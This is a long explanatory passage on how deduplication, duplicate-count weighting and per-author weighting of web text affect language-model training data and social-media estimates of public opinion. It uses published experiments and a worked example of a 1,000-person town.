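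Suppose the filters remove 40% of all documents and 25% of those in the best cluster size. A cluster size with a 31% removal rate then gets a weight of 1 + 9 × 9/15, or 6.4. The developers also trained models on different cluster sizes, and the models' benchmark scores agreed closely with the removal rates. Rehydration generally improved scores.

*K2-V2* uses fixed weights from an earlier corpus. Its developers describe these weights as rules of thumb based on small experiments. The last column below adds up the shares of K2's training mix that came from English web pages, including versions with machine-written questions and answers added at the end.

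| Documents in the cluster | Weight | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.8% |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 25.1% |
| 6 to 100 | 5 | 23.9% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

Penedo and colleagues object that these weights favour the most-copied pages, which they found to be poor when they applied their own filters. In K2's corpus, these pages are mostly templates. This hardly matters in practice, because clusters of over 1,000 documents supplied only about one token in 10,000. The weights of 3 and 5 have far more effect. Documents with at least one copy supplied about two-thirds of K2's web training text.

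Another objection is that fixed weights don't transfer between corpora. The same page belongs to a larger cluster in a collection of 99 crawls than in one of five, so a weight that suits one collection may be wrong for the other. FineWeb2's weights adjust because the developers recalculate the removal rates for each language.

Other developers have compromised. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives larger clusters more weight but caps the weight of very large ones because they are probably spam or boilerplate. *Olmo 3* recognizes the number of copies as a weak sign of quality but discards it, and later repeats documents according to a separate quality score.

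### Using the count without training on the copies

If copies harm training but their number helps identify good text, the obvious solution is to use the number and then delete the copies. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They started with DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens with many duplicates. They drew four samples of 138 billion tokens from it, each in a different way, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample.

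| How they chose the sample | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample documents uniformly at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had seven or more | 45.8 | 40.0 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing scores about 25.

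Uniform sampling does better than one might expect of a method that ignores duplicates, because the sample contains only about one in 28 of the full corpus's tokens. A document with no copies has a 3.6% chance of being selected. A document that appears seven times has a 23% chance of being selected at least once, but only a 2% chance of being selected more than once. Uniform sampling therefore favours widely copied documents without repeating many of them. After full deduplication, every distinct document has the same chance of selection, and the average score falls by 2.7 points.

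The sample that kept whole clusters was meant to preserve the original pattern of copying. On average, widely copied documents should therefore have made up about the same share of the text as in the uniform sample, but that share came from many copies of a few documents instead of single copies of many. This lowered the model's score by 10.3 points and left it no better than guessing on MMLU.

Comparing the second and fourth rows gives the cleanest evidence for using the count, because neither sample repeats a document and the two differ only in whether the number of copies influenced the choice of documents. Using the count raised the average score by 4.1 points and the MMLU score by 11.5, even though the selection rule discarded more than 96% of the documents in the corpus.

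The gap between the two best methods is less convincing, because uniform sampling did better on MMLU. Differences of a point or two may also depend on the software. When Fang and colleagues trained on a version of the corpus that another team had deduplicated, the average was 43.6 instead of 41.7. Choosing one copy each of the most-copied documents until the sample was full should be similar to requiring seven copies, but its reported average of 41.7 and MMLU score of 28.5 are identical to those for full deduplication, which is hard to explain.

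The best results came from combining the number of copies with a quality classifier. Fang and colleagues ranked each document by each measure and used the worse of the two ranks. A model trained on one copy each of the top-ranked documents scored 46.1 on average and 46.0 on MMLU. A template with thousands of copies ranks low if the classifier scores it poorly, and so does a well-written page that nobody copied.

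When good text is scarce, repeating it can be worthwhile. In a second experiment, which started from a much smaller pool, the best rule gave the top documents up to five copies. In another experiment, ten passes through DCLM-baseline beat one pass through the corpus it came from, which is ten times larger, if the researchers strengthened a training setting that discourages overfitting. Chudnovsky and colleagues compared repeats with fresh text of the same quality, while here the alternative was fresh text of lower quality, which is the choice a developer faces after running out of good text.

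### When is a copy a vote?

One possible reason the number of copies predicts quality is that a copy can reflect someone's judgement that the text is worth publishing. If ten editors each read an article and decide to print it, ten people have made that judgement. Repeated crawls and standard legal notices also produce many copies, but without anyone judging the text's quality.

In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe recording two counts for each document in the training data of a Salesforce language model. The number of crawls containing the document indicates how long it stayed online, and the number of web domains containing it indicates how widely it spread. They stored both counts with the text instead of using the number of leftover copies to decide how heavily to weight each document. They also kept several variants from each cluster of near-duplicates,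 so that a document chosen for repetition could appear in slightly different versions.

Nijkamp and colleagues argue for separate counts partly on grounds of openness. FineWeb's decision to deduplicate within each crawl also sets a weight for every long-lived page, but only as a side effect of preparing the data. Anyone who later uses the corpus gets those weights without choosing them, and researchers can't easily tell whether a model improved because of the text itself or because of how often it appeared. With separate counts, a developer can choose the weights at the start of training and change them. Nijkamp and colleagues say their own tests confirmed that frequently copied documents tend to be better, but they give no figures and acknowledge that published evidence was limited.

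The two counts distinguish the common cases quite well, but not all of them:

| Kind of copy | Crawls | Domains | Separate decisions to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post that stays online for ten years | Many | One | One |
| Legal notice on every page of a shop | Many | One | One |
| Agency story in ten newspapers | Few or many | Ten | Up to ten |
| Spam text on 50 sites with one owner | Few or many | 50 | One |

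Counting domains is a problem because it treats each site that carries a text as a separate decision to publish it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash finds many licences in which only the names change, and placeholder text for search engines on many different websites. Metales and colleagues found that news outlets with the same owner often share articles, so the number of domains overstates the number of decisions even in news. Grouping domains by owner would help where the owner is known.

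Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, use repetition across corpora as a sign of quality. They combined existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and kept one copy of each document that appeared in at least two corpora. Repeats within a single corpus did not count. They reason that each team used its own filters, so a document that passed several of them is probably good. In Arabic, this reduced 178 billion tokens of deduplicated text to 54 billion. A model trained on the result scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for one trained on the best single corpus.

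The approach works, but the sources don't select documents independently. CulturaX, one of the Arabic sources, is partly a cleaned version of another, the multilingual edition of C4. A document found in both may be in CulturaX only because the team inherited it. Alrashed and Orabona also note that agreement between sources isn't necessary for quality. The best single Arabic corpus, ArabicWeb24, shared very little with the others, and 94% of its documents remained after the researchers removed duplicates across all the sources.

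Editors and developers may judge a text worth publishing or keeping without agreeing with it. An editor may print a column to provoke readers who disagree with it, and a developer's filter checks the punctuation, not the argument. Ten reprints are therefore weak evidence that ten editors share the column's view, and no evidence of what readers think.

### What benchmark scores leave out

None of these experiments tested whether a model describes public opinion more accurately. The benchmarks cover areas such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, using questions with right and wrong answers. If well-edited pages contain more correct answers, a policy that favours those pages will raise the scores. An opinion held by many people who write badly, or who write where nobody copies them, has no effect on the scores.

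Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks they used for FineWeb2 do not measure bias or diversity. Fang and colleagues warn that resampling documents can strengthen biases in a corpus. For example, if moderately copied pages get a weight of 10, a newspaper column that several outlets reprinted can count as much as ten uncopied personal blog posts, each by a different person. The rule that requires seven copies would drop all ten posts.

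Deduplication can also remove information that a researcher needs to count people. Lee and colleagues point out that text crediting a source often recurs across documents. A tool that deletes repeated passages might delete only the credit, and a model would then learn the content without its source. The same could happen to an author's name and short biography at the end of every article they wrote, which a researcher would need to connect those articles.

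A researcher who studies opinion should keep a record of each cluster of copies even after reducing it to one document. The record should include the domains, the dates and any names on the copies. The researcher can then count repeated crawls of one page once, and still use separate reprints to study what editors choose to print.

### Deduplication in the town of 1,000

In the town from the first section, 30% of people support a proposal, but 74.8% of the 10,000 posts do. If a website copies one supportive post 5,000 times, the supportive share of posts rises to 12,480 out of 15,000, or 83.2%. Deleting the copies removes about a sixth of the total error, but the share returns only to 74.8%, which is still 44.8 points too high.

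The rest remains because the ten heavy writers wrote 910 different posts each, and a duplicate detector would not remove any of them. Even if half of each heavy writer's posts were exact repeats of their other posts, deleting the repeats would lower the heavy writers' share of the text only to 70.5%.

The choice between deleting and reweighting depends on how the copying is spread out. Suppose that instead of copying one post 5,000 times, websites copy 500 different supportive posts ten times each. The raw text share is again 83.2%, but the policies now give different results:

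| Policy | One post copied 5,000 times | 500 posts copied ten times each |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Keep one document per cluster | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| K2's weights | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Weight 10 for small clusters, 1 for huge ones | 74.8% | 82.6% |

The last row imitates FineWeb2's method, on the assumption that clusters of 11 documents have the lowest removal rate. Both K2's and FineWeb2's weights prevent a single heavily copied post from dominating the corpus. But when many posts are copied a few times each, the weights bring back half or more of the distortion that deletion removed. That could be acceptable in exchange for better text in general, but it makes the corpus a worse guide to the town's opinion.

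Deleting copies can also move the text share away from the truth, because distortions can cancel each other out. If the website had copied a post against the proposal 5,000 times, removing the copies would raise the supporting share of the text from 49.9% back to 74.8%.

Copies sometimes represent different people. Suppose a campaign writes a letter in favour of the proposal, and each of the 272 silent supporters posts it under their own name. The corpus now contains a statement from all 300 supporters. If a deduplication tool keeps only one of the 272 identical texts, at most 29 supporters still have anything in the corpus. The tool would treat 272 copies from a single spammer the same way, because only the names distinguish the two cases.

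## Does counting people instead of words give a better picture?

Giving each writer equal weight, however much they wrote, removes the error that prolific authors cause. In most tests on real data, this gives a more accurate picture of a population. But it still leaves out people who never write, gives fake accounts more influence, and requires knowing who wrote what.

### Averaging tweets by user

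The clearest test used tweets to predict facts about US counties. *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions* (Giorgi, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2018) predicted four figures already available from surveys or official records: median household income, the percentage of people with a bachelor's degree, average life satisfaction, and the death rate from heart disease. The researchers started with a random 10% of all tweets from July 2009 to April 2014 and a random 1% from the next ten months. They placed users in counties by map coordinates or the location in their profiles, kept tweets in English, and dropped users with fewer than 30 tweets. This left 1.53 billion tweets by 5.25 million users.

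They then compared three ways of calculating how common a word is in a county. They divided its count by the number of tweets, divided its count by the total number of words, or worked out its share of each user's words and averaged those shares. If user $i$ wrote $T_i$ words, $c_i$ of which were the word in question, and the county has $m$ users, the last two methods give

$$\text{per word} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i T_i} \qquad\qquad \text{per user} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{T_i}$$

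Suppose a county has two users. One wrote 9,000 words, including "traffic" 90 times, and the other wrote 1,000 words and never used it. The frequency of "traffic" is 0.9% if we pool all their words, but 0.5% if we calculate each user's rate and average the two.

For each method, the researchers fitted a regression relating language to income and the other figures in nine-tenths of the counties, then used it to predict those figures for the remaining tenth. They repeated this until every county had a prediction. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and true values.

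| How they averaged | Income | Education | Life satisfaction | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per tweet | .68 | .80 | .26 | .70 |
| Per word | .73 | .80 | .37 | .70 |
| Per user | .82 | .88 | .47 | .75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between counties that the predictions account for. Averaging per user instead of per word raises that share from 53% to 67% for income and from 14% to 22% for life satisfaction. All three rows use the same tweets, so the improvement comes entirely from how the researchers weighted them.

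Most of the gain from averaging per user comes from limiting the influence of very active accounts. When Giorgi and colleagues removed everyone with more than 500 tweets in the sample (about 5,000 in reality), the per-word method reached .81 for income, .87 for education, .44 for life satisfaction and .75 for heart disease. That is nearly as good as averaging per user. The 611,661 accounts they removed were about 12% of those with at least 30 tweets. Some probably belonged to organisations or bots, so the gain doesn't come only from removing talkative individuals.

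A much stricter limit of 50 tweets removed 4.67 million accounts and lost most of the improvement. When the researchers averaged per user, removing the most active accounts did not help, which suggests that these accounts do little harm once all accounts are counted equally.

Averaging per user requires enough text from each person. On a sample a tenth of the size, it did worse than averaging all the available words for education (.74 against .77) and life satisfaction (.28 against .34). It did slightly better for income and equally well for heart disease. The weaker results are partly because the minimum of 30 tweets per user excluded about a third of the smaller sample.

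Counting people also gave better results in an earlier test by Aron Culotta. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) reports that it raised the average correlation with 27 health statistics from .59 to .63. Culotta's data covered only the 100 most populous counties, according to *TED-On* (2019), a framework for finding errors in studies of online behaviour.

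In *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2023) estimated depression and anxiety for each user before averaging by county and week. They judged whether an estimate was dependable by how many people it covered. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability passed 0.8 with at least 50 users and reached 0.9 with 200.

These studies do not test whether the share of users who express a view matches the share of the population who hold it. A regression is fitted to known county figures, so it can correct for any bias that is the same everywhere. Simply counting the supporters of a proposal does not correct for that bias.

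### Tweets, users and polls in 2016

Polls allow a more direct comparison for the 2016 US presidential election. In *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, Bovet, Morone and Makse (2018) collected 171 million tweets that mentioned Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, posted by 11 million users between June and election day. They trained a classifier on tweets with partisan hashtags and assigned each user to the candidate whom most of their tweets favoured. To limit the effect of bots, they kept only tweets sent from Twitter's own apps.

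Trump's supporters averaged 3.9 tweets on each day they were active, and Clinton's averaged 2.6. The result therefore depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Clinton | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets (estimate) | 48% | 52% |
| Users, counted again each day | 58% | 42% |
| Users, counted once over five months | 70% | 30% |
| National polls (estimate) | 52% | 48% |

These percentages leave out users whose tweets were evenly split. The first row is each side's average share of daily users multiplied by its tweets per user. The last row comes from a formula that Bovet and colleagues fitted to the polls, in which Clinton's poll share is 0.415 plus 0.185 times her share of daily Twitter users.

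Unlike counting tweets, counting users correctly puts Clinton ahead of Trump. But the user count is 18 points off the polls, while the tweet count is off by only about four. Clinton had far more supporters on Twitter, but Trump's supporters posted more, so the two distortions largely cancelled out in the tweet count. Counting each user once removed only the second distortion, which made the estimate worse.

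Counting each user once per day falls in between, because someone who tweeted on 50 days is counted 50 times. Trump also led among users with at least 67 tweets in the collection, so an analyst who kept only active users would have picked the wrong leader too.

User counts tracked changes in opinion much better than they measured its level. After smoothing, the daily share of users correlated with the polls at .93 and led them by about ten days, but a ten-point change on Twitter corresponded to a change of less than two points in the polls. Bovet and colleagues found that most of the movement came from Clinton's supporters joining the conversation around big events and then leaving, so even a count of people partly measures who chooses to post that day.

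### How many people use a word?

Language researchers can similarly count how often a word occurs or how many people use it. In experiments, people recognise common words faster than rare ones, and researchers long attributed this to how often a person has met each word. In 2006, Adelman, Brown and Quesada showed that the number of different contexts a word occurs in predicts recognition speed better than its total frequency does.

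Johns (2021) extended the idea to people by counting how many of 334,345 Reddit users had used each word at least once in their comments, which totalled about 55 billion words. This count was a better predictor of how people process words than raw frequency was. However, every user in his data had written more than 3,000 comments, so he counted only prolific people. The number of subreddits in which a word appeared was also a better predictor than raw frequency, so variety of topics may matter as well as variety of people.

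A plain count of users is hard to compare between words because frequent words naturally have more users. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2011), in *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups*, solved this by dividing the number of people who used a word by the number one would expect if all the words in the corpus were shuffled at random among its authors. If the word makes up a fraction $f$ of the text and person $i$ wrote $T_i$ words, the expected number of users is approximately

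$$\tilde{U} = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-f T_i}\right)$$

A ratio near 1 means people use the word about as widely as its frequency suggests, and a low ratio means a few people repeat it. In a Usenet group about the Linux operating system, "thanks" and "redhat", the name of a software company, each occurred just over 4,100 times in half a year. The ratio was 1.19 for "thanks" and 0.75 for "redhat".

The same ratio can reveal a prolific author's pet phrase in a corpus. In the example town, 90 light writers wrote 10 posts each and 10 heavy writers wrote 910 each. If a phrase appears in 1,000 of the 10,000 posts, the expected number of users is about 67. If only the 10 heavy writers used it, the ratio is 10/67, or about 0.15.

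Altmann and colleagues also found that words with a low ratio tended to fade. Spread across users explained 9.9% of the variation in how words' frequencies changed over two years in the Linux group and 22.0% in a hip-hop group. Frequency explained less than 0.5% in both groups.

This did not hold on Reddit. Stewart and Eisenstein (2018), in *Making "fetch" happen*, followed 1,120 slang and other nonstandard words that became more common between 2013 and 2016. Spread across users explained only 0.4% of the variation in the words' growth over two years, compared with 21.4% for initial frequency. Stewart and Eisenstein suggest that Reddit is too fragmented for a word's popularity in one community to carry over to others. They also measured growth only among words that had succeeded, whereas Altmann and colleagues included words that declined, which left more variation for spread to explain.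 Even if the number of people who use a word does little to predict its future, it is still informative about the word's current use.

### Caps and partial weights

Author-level weighting doesn't have to treat everyone equally. If an author with $v_i$ posts receives a total weight of $g(v_i)$, and a fraction $x_i$ of those posts express the view, the weighted share of the view is

$$\frac{\sum_i g(v_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i g(v_i)}$$

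Every post counts equally when $g(v) = v$, and every author counts equally when $g(v) = 1$. A cap of $c$ posts sets $g(v)$ to $v$ or $c$, whichever is smaller, and a square-root weight sets it to $\sqrt{v}$. A researcher can apply any of these by weighting each post by $g(v_i)/v_i$ or by keeping a random selection of each author's posts.

In the town, 20 of the 90 light writers and 8 of the 10 heavy writers support the proposal, so 28% of writers support it, compared with 30% of the population.

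| Rule | Share for the proposal | Effective number of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Count every post | 74.8% | 12 |
| At most one post per author per day | 68.6% | 15 |
| At most 100 posts per author | 52.6% | 33 |
| Square root of the number of posts | 52.0% | 34 |
| At most 10 posts per author | 28.0% | 100 |
| Every author equal | 28.0% | 100 |

A cap of 10 posts per writer matches equal weighting here only because every light writer wrote exactly 10 posts. In a real corpus, where many people post once, someone with 10 posts would still count ten times as much as someone with one.

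In *Tweet Emotion Dynamics*, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2022) built a corpus of tweets from the United States and Canada, keeping only one tweet per user per day to reduce the influence of prolific users and commercial accounts. They also removed retweets and tweets with links. A daily limit works well against accounts that post hundreds of times a day but less well against people who post steadily. In the table, heavy writers are assumed to post every day of the year, so each still has 365 posts after the limit, compared with 10 for a light writer.

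There is a statistical argument for giving prolific authors somewhat more weight than others. A single post is a noisy sign of what someone thinks or how they usually write, and more posts give a better estimate. If $B$ is the variance between authors and $W$ is the variance between posts by the same author, the most precise average gives an author with $n$ posts a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{B + W/n}$$

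This weight rises with the number of posts but levels off. If $W$ is ten times $B$, an author with 10 posts gets half of the maximum weight and an author with 910 gets 99%. The heavy writer counts about twice as much as the light one, compared with 91 times as much when counting posts, and the share for the proposal is 33%. But the formula assumes that how much people write is unrelated to what they think. If heavy writers tend to favor one side, the weighting makes the estimate more precise but also brings back some of the original bias.

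### Adjusting for age, income and education

Even when each author has equal weight, the sample includes only people who write. Pollsters adjust for unrepresentative samples by weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If people over 65 make up 20% of a county but only 4% of its Twitter users, each of those users counts five times.

Twitter does not supply most of this information, so researchers have to infer it. Barberá (2016), in *Less is more?*, trained classifiers to estimate American users' age, gender, race, income, party and likelihood of voting. Such estimates can be rough. In Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, estimated income correlated at only .41 with the income people reported.

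That paper tested whether weights based on such estimates improve predictions for US counties. The outcomes were heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and the percentage of adults in poor or fair health. Averaging per user without any correction gave a mean correlation of .640. The standard weights often made it worse:

| What the weights correct for | Standard weights | Adapted weights |
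|---|---|---|
| Age | .487 | .624 |
| Gender | .641 | .639 |
| Income | .599 | .674 |
| Education | .648 | .648 |

Giorgi and colleagues found two causes. Software that estimates age or income from language tends to place people too close to the average, so it finds too few in the extreme groups. Some groups also have very few users in a small county. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 2 of the county's 100 users, each of those two counts ten times, and anything unusual about them can heavily skew the result.

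To get the adapted weights in the table, the researchers first stretched the estimates to match the known make-up of Twitter's users, then merged neighbouring groups until each had at least 50 people. They also tried smoothing, which adds $k$ imaginary users with the same make-up as the population. With $k = 10$, the group in the example has 4 of 110 users, and the weight falls from 10 to 5.5. Their best combination raised the explained variation by 53% for life satisfaction and by 17.8% on average over the four outcomes. They chose the settings that worked best on these same counties, so the gain elsewhere may be smaller.

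For opinions, demographic weights help only if the people who write resemble non-writers of the same age, income or education. Suppose 80 of the town's 100 writers are under 40 and 16 of them support the proposal, while 12 of the 20 older writers do. Support among all the writers is then 28%. If half the population is under 40, weighting by age gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. The true figure is 30%, so weighting raises the error from 2 points to 10, because older writers support the proposal more than non-writers their age do.

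Weights also can't correct a misreading of the text. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, compared tweets with surveys in 1,208 counties. Although they averaged by user, two popular ways of scoring positive words gave higher scores to counties where people were less satisfied with their lives, with correlations of −.21 and −.27. Demographic weights changed the two methods' correlations by no more than about .10. Much of the problem came from a few very common words, such as "lol" and "love", which people used more in less happy places. Removing three words from one of the word lists changed its correlation with happiness from −.13 to .13.

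### Fake accounts

Kjell and colleagues argue that averaging by person largely solves the problem of bots, since everything a bot posts becomes a single data point. This is true of one bot with a million posts, but someone who runs many accounts is counted once for each account.

Suppose someone in the town creates 500 fake accounts that each publish 10 posts in favour of the proposal. The town now appears to have 600 writers, of whom 528 are in favour, so weighting writers equally gives 88%, while counting posts gives 83.2%. Equal weighting was almost exactly right before the attack, but it is now further from the truth than counting posts.

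Weighting authors equally also makes the result easier to manipulate. Adding 44 fake accounts with one post each raises support among apparent writers from 28% to 50%. If a researcher counts posts instead, those 44 posts move the result by about a tenth of a percentage point. The people and companies behind the paid posts and content farms described earlier already use many names, so they would benefit from equal weighting without changing their methods.

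A minimum number of posts makes disposable accounts harder to use, but it also removes ordinary people. If a researcher applied the 30-tweet minimum from Giorgi and colleagues' first study to the town's posts, only the 10 heavy writers would remain, and support would appear to be 80%. Requiring accounts to be several years old would exclude fewer light writers, though an attacker can buy old accounts. A compromise is to count a new account with one post but give it less weight than an established author.

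### Silent people

Even a perfect count of writers leaves out everyone who wrote nothing. If a fraction $w$ of the population writes, then

$$\text{population share} = w \times \text{writer share} + (1-w) \times \text{silent share}$$

The corpus contains no information about the silent share, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the town, $w$ is 10% and the writer share is 28%, so the population share could be between 2.8% and 92.8%. Neither more posts from the same 100 writers nor better weights would narrow this range.

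Narrower estimates therefore rely on an assumption about the missing people, usually that they resemble the writers as a whole or writers of the same age and income. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), which used 2.6 billion social media posts to compare rural and urban counties, acknowledges that observational data can't fully settle who speaks. Silence also varies by subject. *TED-On* notes that people may avoid posting about sensitive health problems, so even someone who writes every day may be silent on the topic a researcher is studying.

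A small survey helps more with this problem than a much larger corpus. If a researcher surveys 100 randomly chosen silent townspeople and about 30 support the proposal, the 95% range for the whole town shrinks from 90 points wide to about 16. This assumes that the people chosen respond, but people who never post may also be harder to recruit.

### Could developers do this in pretraining?

The change to the training objective is simple. In ordinary pretraining, each author's average loss $L_i$ counts in proportion to $T_i$, the number of tokens they wrote. A developer could instead minimise

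$$L = \frac{\sum_i T_i^{\alpha} L_i}{\sum_i T_i^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha = 1$ is ordinary pretraining, $\alpha = 0$ makes every author count equally, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives square-root weights. In the earlier example, where every post says that its writer is for or against the proposal, the best prediction for "for" falls from 74.8% to 28% when authors count equally. The model would then reproduce the writer share.

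Counting people is hard mainly because Common Crawl doesn't record who wrote the text. Some pages don't name an author, and a single page may contain comments by 50 people. The same person may use different names on different sites, and the name on an article may be invented, as with the fictitious experts on AI-written content sites. Software could try to link accounts by writing style, but it would sometimes merge different people or split one person into several, and correct links would expose people who had chosen to stay anonymous.

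Developers could weight by website instead, since they usually have the address, but a website is a poor substitute for an author. If the town's 90 light writers all use one forum and each heavy writer has a personal blog, there are 11 sites. Support is 22% on the forum and 100% on eight of the ten blogs. Giving each site equal weight produces

$$\frac{0.222 + 8}{11} = 74.7\%$$

which is almost the same as counting posts. If everyone posts on the same forum, weighting by website changes nothing. It also gives extra votes to anyone who runs several sites.

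Equal weighting also has practical drawbacks. It requires a post by a light writer in the town to count 91 times as much as a post by a heavy one. To achieve this through sampling, a developer must either discard 900 of each heavy writer's 910 posts or repeat each light writer's posts 91 times for every pass through the heavy writers' posts. Discarding wastes text, and a model may memorise posts repeated so often. Adjusting the loss instead avoids the repetition, but the model then learns mostly from a small part of the text it processes. Square-root weights reduce the ratio from 91 to about 9.5.

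Privacy research has a working precedent in *user-level differential privacy*, which guarantees that a trained model would have been almost the same without any one person's data. More precisely, adding or removing everything one person wrote changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

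To achieve this, the usual method groups the training text by user. At each step, it selects some users and works out how each one's text would change the model's parameters. If $u_i$ is the change for user $i$ and its length is greater than a limit $C$, the method shrinks it to length $C$. It then adds up the changes from the $m$ selected users and includes random noise:

$$\text{update} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_i u_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

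With a limit of 1, a change of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a change of length 0.5 stays as it is. The limit caps each person's influence, but people below it can still have different amounts of influence. The noise hides whether a particular person took part. A developer who only wants to restrain prolific authors could leave out the noise, which would avoid most of the loss in accuracy but give up the privacy guarantee.

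Google has used this approach to train models that suggest the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, which shows that language models can learn useful things even when training limits each user's influence. But keyboard models are tiny compared with general-purpose language models, and text on a phone is already grouped by user, unlike text in a web crawl. The guarantee also applies to accounts rather than people, so someone with 500 accounts could have up to 500 times the influence allowed for one account.

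Weighting text by author is most practical for sources with stable account names, such as forums, question-and-answer sites and product reviews. Wikipedia records who made each edit, but most articles have several authors, so a developer would have to divide the tokens among them. The rest of the web would need better author records before developers could weight it this way.

### Should every writer count the same?

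Giving each person equal weight makes sense for estimating how many people support a proposal, but less sense for learning chemistry. A chemist who has written 900 accurate explanations should probably have more influence on what a model learns about the subject than someone who has posted one guess. If 90 people repeat a common misconception and 10 specialists correct it, equal weighting gives the misconception 90% of the influence, however much the specialists write.

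*Whom should we sense in “social sensing”* (2016) examines which users are most useful for predictions from social media. It describes the usual approach as one tweet, one vote, and gives cases in which a selected group might do better. Cinemas' tweets about their programmes could predict ticket sales better than tweets from ordinary filmgoers, and experts might be the best guide to tomorrow's stock prices. But people who constantly post about their health would be a poor guide to a flu epidemic, because they may fall ill at different times from everyone else.

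Volume is only a rough sign of expertise, though. Kim and Noh found that the most active commenters on Naver were more hostile than the rest, and Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found only a weak link between how much Amazon reviewers wrote and how good their reviews were. Ordinary pretraining gives prolific writers more influence whether or not they know their subject. If the aim is to learn from knowledgeable people, it would be better to weight text by a separate measure of accuracy or quality than by how much its author wrote.

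A developer could combine the two approaches by selecting factual and technical text for quality and limiting each author's share of text about politics or values. But many documents contain both kinds of text. An article against a new road may include traffic figures that a model should learn and a judgement about the value of quiet streets that should count as one person's view. Separating them would require a classifier to identify the factual sentences, and its mistakes would create a new bias. Limiting each author's share within each topic would be simpler. A chemist could then contribute hundreds of explanations on different subjects, but nobody could supply most of the text about one local road.
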